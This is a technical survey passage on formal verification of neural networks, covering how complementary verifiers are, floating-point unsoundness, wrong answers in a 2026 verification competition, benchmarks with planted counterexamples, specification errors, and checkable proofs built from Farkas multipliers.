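A ranking doesn't show whether a lower-placed tool can solve problems that the winner can't. König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network and a radius of 0.012, using the default settings. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of processor time. The table gives the results for ReLU networks:

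| Data | Verifiers | Instances | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Five CPU-based | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| MNIST | Three GPU-based | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five CPU-based | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three GPU-based | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. The gap between the last two columns only weakly supports this, because one poor verifier can make the last column small. The last column may also contain errors. For tanh networks on MNIST, König lists only one suitable CPU-based verifier, VeriNet, so the two columns should match, but König reports 556 instances solved by at least one verifier and none solved by all.

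The tanh results show complementary strengths more clearly. On MNIST, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances, while the GPU-based verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved 319 between them. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved none, while the other two solved 497 between them. König also found that nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but each solved many instances that the other didn't.

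Combining verifiers could have helped less in 2026, because all the other tools together could have added at most 209 instances to those α,β-CROWN solved. Of those 209, 77 were the vision-transformer instances for which only ACT claimed a proof. The leading tools also contain several methods that teams would have entered separately in earlier competitions, so their scores may already include some of the benefit of combining verifiers.

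The two leading tools still differ slightly. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to prove three of the instances, taking 298, 481 and 518 seconds. On another instance, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out without finding one. Running both tools would have settled 39 of the 60 instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN alone.

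## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A verifier can give a wrong answer even if its method is provably sound. The soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the program that implements the method may contain bugs. Even a correct answer of "holds" covers only the specified property, which may not be the one the user cares about.

### Rounding inside the verifier

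Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven decimal digits in single precision and 16 in double. The resulting rounding errors can lead a verifier to a false proof. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a verifier has to prove that a sum is at most 10.0 when its two terms are at most 9.96 and 0.07. The true upper bound is 10.03, but ordinary rounding turns this into 10.0, and the verifier wrongly returns "holds". Outward rounding prevents such errors by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The upper bound becomes 10.1, and the property stays unproved. The interval is slightly too wide, but it always contains the exact result.

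Outward rounding is easy to add to interval methods but not to verifiers that rely on a linear or mixed-integer solver. These solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than some tolerance. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how, in 2021, Zombori and others exploited numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver to mislead a complete verifier. Szász and colleagues repeated the test and got results for eight verifier configurations, three of which failed, including MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

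*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents efficient ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. Jia and Rinard conclude that users who want sound results have few tools to choose from, especially if they run their networks on accelerated software. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

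### The network that actually runs

Outward rounding gives valid bounds on the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. The deployed network may output something else, because rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0, because 2^24 + 1 has one binary digit too many and rounds to 2^24. In double precision the result is 1. If the order is changed to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, the result is 1 in both.

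A verifier that uses the second order computes the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding. This interval contains the exact result, but a deployed network that adds the same numbers in the first order, in single precision, outputs 0. A neuron in a real network adds hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. The order can also change from one run to the next.

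Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier copies that order, the precision and the rounding. If any order is possible, some inputs have an output outside the computed interval. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't solve this, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. The result extends to CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, which are no better than intervals at bounding a plain sum of constants. Exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the verifier would still be checking a different network from the deployed one.

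To test real verifiers, researchers altered an MNIST classifier so that it works normally on some computers and fails on others. One version is 98.11% accurate in one numerical precision and 0.11% accurate in the other. Three other versions depend on the order in which numbers are added. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the network that depends on precision. All ten configurations also missed the hardest of the three networks that depend on order, although that network worked normally in all eight environments where the researchers ran it.

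These networks were built to deceive, so we can learn little from the results about how often rounding changes the label in an ordinary network. A standard bound from numerical analysis suggests that such changes are rare. The rounding error in a single-precision sum of n numbers, in whatever order they are added, is at most about (n − 1) · 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. This bound is about 0.006 for 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, but about 4 for the three numbers 2^24, 1 and −2^24.

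A verifier could widen every neuron's interval by this amount without finding the worst order. It would need the precision of the deployed software, and that software would have to add up the same products, which some fast convolution routines don't do. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point execution for certificates that rely on a Lipschitz constant. Even in exact arithmetic, these certificates can be wrong if the constant is an underestimate.

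Another option is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Among the tools in the 2026 competition, PyRAT is sound for floating-point arithmetic according to its developers, but only when it runs on a CPU.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the answers that were incorrect or came without a valid counterexample:

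| Tool | Answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 answers on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. The count combines two very different failures. A tool may return "holds" for a property that is false, or return "violated" without supplying a valid counterexample, even if one exists.

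Agate's answers seem to be mostly of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid and contributed to the poor result. The bug can't explain every case. On three benchmarks, Agate had so many penalties that at least 14 must concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are correct, no counterexamples exist for these properties, and Agate's verdicts themselves were wrong.

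The more serious problem is that the count misses any false "holds" for which no other tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox's developer calls its "holds" answers unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 of them and penalised only two of its answers of any kind. A tool can even gain points on average by guessing "holds", provided fewer than one guess in 16 is penalised.

The same applies to the 77 vision-transformer instances for which only ACT claimed a proof. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem because its correct answers are known in advance, but so far the organisers only plan to explore using such answers in the scoring.

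### When is a counterexample valid?

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the specification, which can change the problem. For example, the two-neuron network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) satisfies f ≤ 2 on the square [−1, 1]². If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.001 outside the square, (1.001, 0) becomes a counterexample, with an output of 2.002. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed version.

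The choice of tolerance can greatly change how many of a tool's results are judged incorrect. In the 2025 competition, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results with no tolerance and 437 with a tolerance of one millionth, according to Kaulen and colleagues. This is probably because the tolerance made more of the other tools' counterexamples valid, which contradicted SobolBox's "holds" answers.

For 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. There were three possible outcomes:

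- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool gets full points, and tools that answered "holds" get a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but "holds" answers go unpunished.
- Otherwise the tool that submitted the counterexample gets the penalty.

Under these rules, a tool could submit (1, 0) as a counterexample to f ≤ 2. The output is exactly 2, which satisfies the property but is close enough to a violation to earn full points. A tool that proves f ≤ 2 also gets full points, so two tools can contradict each other without either being penalised. The organisers call the rule a compromise. It stops a tolerance from making a true property count as false, and the fixed software makes the verdicts reproducible. But the reference run also rounds, so the verdict on borderline inputs may depend on the software version.

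### Planting counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks that contain known but well-hidden counterexamples. It was partly a response to the 2023 competition, in which the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

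To build a test network, they generate random inputs with random labels. Around half of the inputs they choose a counterexample near the edge of the perturbation set, with a wrong label as its target. They then train the network on two losses. The first is

max(0, score of correct label − score of wrong label + 0.01),

evaluated at the planted point. It reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead further. A larger lead would make the point easier to find. The second loss is adversarial training, which removes the counterexamples that attacks can find.

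The two losses conflict, because an attack may find the planted point or its neighbours. Training on each new attack also tends to undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues train on all the perturbations from the last 300 rounds. Afterwards they run much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and keep only the planted points that these attacks miss.

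The result is 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In two networks examined more closely, the planted counterexamples lie on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the perturbation sets have radii of 0.5 and 0.2, so the misclassified regions are easy to miss.

The benchmark exposed errors in three established verifiers. One network with average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image by its mean, had nine hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for all nine when splitting neurons and for six when splitting inputs. NeuralSAT returned "holds" for nine and three, respectively. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which was written for pooling windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps. For other windows, it computed invalid bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

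Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. SuperSimple is one of the tools that build on auto_LiRPA, and many tools use the Gurobi optimiser. The 2023 version of Marabou missed 29 of 30 hidden counterexamples on one tanh network and two vision transformers, returning "holds" each time. Its developers suspect that its interaction with Gurobi is responsible, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

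PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supports the vision transformers. Passing the test is weaker evidence about a verifier's soundness than failing it, because instances on which the verifier times out don't test soundness and the networks have at most 75 inputs.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 60-instance version of SoundnessBench used in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and SuperSimple's simple attack found none. This version's two networks use only basic layers, so it can't reveal mistakes in how verifiers handle pooling or attention.

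Developers can also test a verifier without knowing the right answers. ACT compares its bounds on neurons' values with the actual values in sample runs. If a value lies outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain, the code that computed the bounds contains a mistake.

### What the specification leaves out

Even a bug-free verifier can only check the specification it receives. Competition specifications are easy to get wrong because they describe a counterexample rather than the property itself. If A is the correct label and B and C are the alternatives, a counterexample is an input for which B or C scores higher than A. If someone writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier checks whether both can score higher than A on the same input. It may correctly answer that they can't, even though B alone scores higher than A on half of the perturbation set.

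The file format was a source of errors. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

A robustness certificate covers one perturbation set around one input. Certified accuracy combines these results over a set of test images to estimate the share of similar new images that the network would classify correctly and robustly. It guarantees nothing about any particular new image. A user can run the verifier on a new image, but this can prove only that the label doesn't change within the perturbation set, and a label proved robust may still be wrong.

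Specifications that cover more than small changes to pixels usually depend on a model, which may be inaccurate:

- The distribution-shift benchmark covers slanted handwritten digits. A second network generates them, so a proof applies to the images this network can produce, which may not include every slanted digit.
- In safeNLP, each input set is the smallest box that contains the numerical representations of several variants of a sentence. Another rewording with the same meaning may lie outside it.
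- The cersyve benchmark concerns safety certificates for control systems and covers every state within fixed limits. This is much broader than a neighbourhood of one input, but the proof relies on a model of how the system moves.
- For the quadrotor controller, that model is itself a small trained network, which only approximates the physics.

Sometimes the verified network isn't the one intended for use. Database researchers have proposed learned indexes, which arrange several networks in a tree and use one network's prediction to choose the next. Verifiers don't handle this choice well, so the nn4sys benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement doesn't carry over to the original design.

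### Making the verifier show its work

Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network. For a "holds" answer to be checkable without trusting the verifier, the verifier has to supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. Such proofs are usually based on Farkas' lemma, the theorem that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply each by a non-negative number and add the results to get a contradiction.

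Suppose both ReLUs of the two-neuron network are on, so that f = 2·x1. A violation of f ≤ 2.5 would require

2.5 ≤ 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 1.

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding it to the first gives 2.5 + 2·x1 ≤ 2·x1 + 2, or 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 prove that there is no counterexample in this case. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them may take a sophisticated solver.

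A complete proof has the shape of the verifier's search tree, with a list of multipliers for each branch that ends in a contradiction. Three such branches suffice here. In the first, the ReLU on x1 − x2 is unstable, so its output a2 has to satisfy the relaxation instead:

| Branch | Inequalities a violation must satisfy | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | 2.5 ≤ a2; a2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1; x1 ≤ 1; −x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
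| First on, second off | 2.5 ≤ x1 + x2; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| Both on | 2.5 ≤ 2·x1; x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced proofs of this kind for neural networks. Its checker first confirms that the proof starts from the right network and property. It then checks that each split in the tree covers both cases and that each branch ends in a contradiction. Verifiers also tighten bounds along the way. Farkas' lemma alone can't justify a step through a ReLU, because the ReLU isn't linear, so the proof records such steps as lemmas. For example, multipliers may show that a ReLU's input is at most 5, and a separate rule then lets the checker conclude that its output is at most 5.

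The solver's multipliers contain rounding errors, but small errors rarely matter. If the solver returns 1.999 instead of 2 for the last branch, the sum becomes 2.5 ≤ 1.999 + 0.001·x1, which is still a contradiction because x1 is at most 1. If an error is large enough to remove the contradiction, the checker rejects the branch. Isac and colleagues suggest passing such a branch to a slower solver that also produces proofs, and inserting its proof into the tree.

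### Proof checkers in 2025 and 2026

The checker can also contain bugs, and Isac and colleagues treat it as code that users have to trust, though it is much shorter than a verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a system for both writing programs and proving theorems about them. The proof of the checker's soundness includes a version of Farkas' lemma, so users have to trust only Imandra itself.

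A checker can also avoid arithmetic errors by using exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes checkers that do this and accept certificates from any solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one contradiction grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. For a single branch, this check takes far less computation than solving the linear program.

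Most of the overhead probably comes from the number of branches. Reluplex needed an average of 37,000 splits for one ACAS Xu property. If the proof stored an 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 ReLUs in each branch, it would take about 90 megabytes per network, not counting lemmas. The largest quadrotor proof described earlier involved about 1.5 billion subproblems. Storing it would take about 75 gigabytes, even at only 100 bytes for each finished branch. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explores ways to shrink such proofs.

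Proofs can also help the search, which may offset part of the overhead. An inequality whose multiplier is zero is not needed for the contradiction, so the verifier can drop the split it came from, much as BICCOS does. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs this way to learn clauses like those in NeuralSAT.

The tools that win competitions don't have to produce proofs yet. In principle they could, because the slopes and multipliers that α,β-CROWN computes for each branch serve the same purpose as Farkas multipliers. But the bounds on the hidden neurons would also need proofs, which could mean thousands of extra lists of multipliers. Ladner and colleagues cite recent work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating proofs, and name mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

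A checked proof protects the user against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it applies only to the network in exact arithmetic and the specification as written. Researchers are trying to use verification results to prove statements about whole systems. Their tool, Vehicle, passes properties to neural network verifiers and uses the answers in an interactive theorem prover. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) lists using checked proofs from verifiers as future work. Until then, a theorem about an entire aircraft or robot may depend on a verifier's answer that the theorem prover has not checked.
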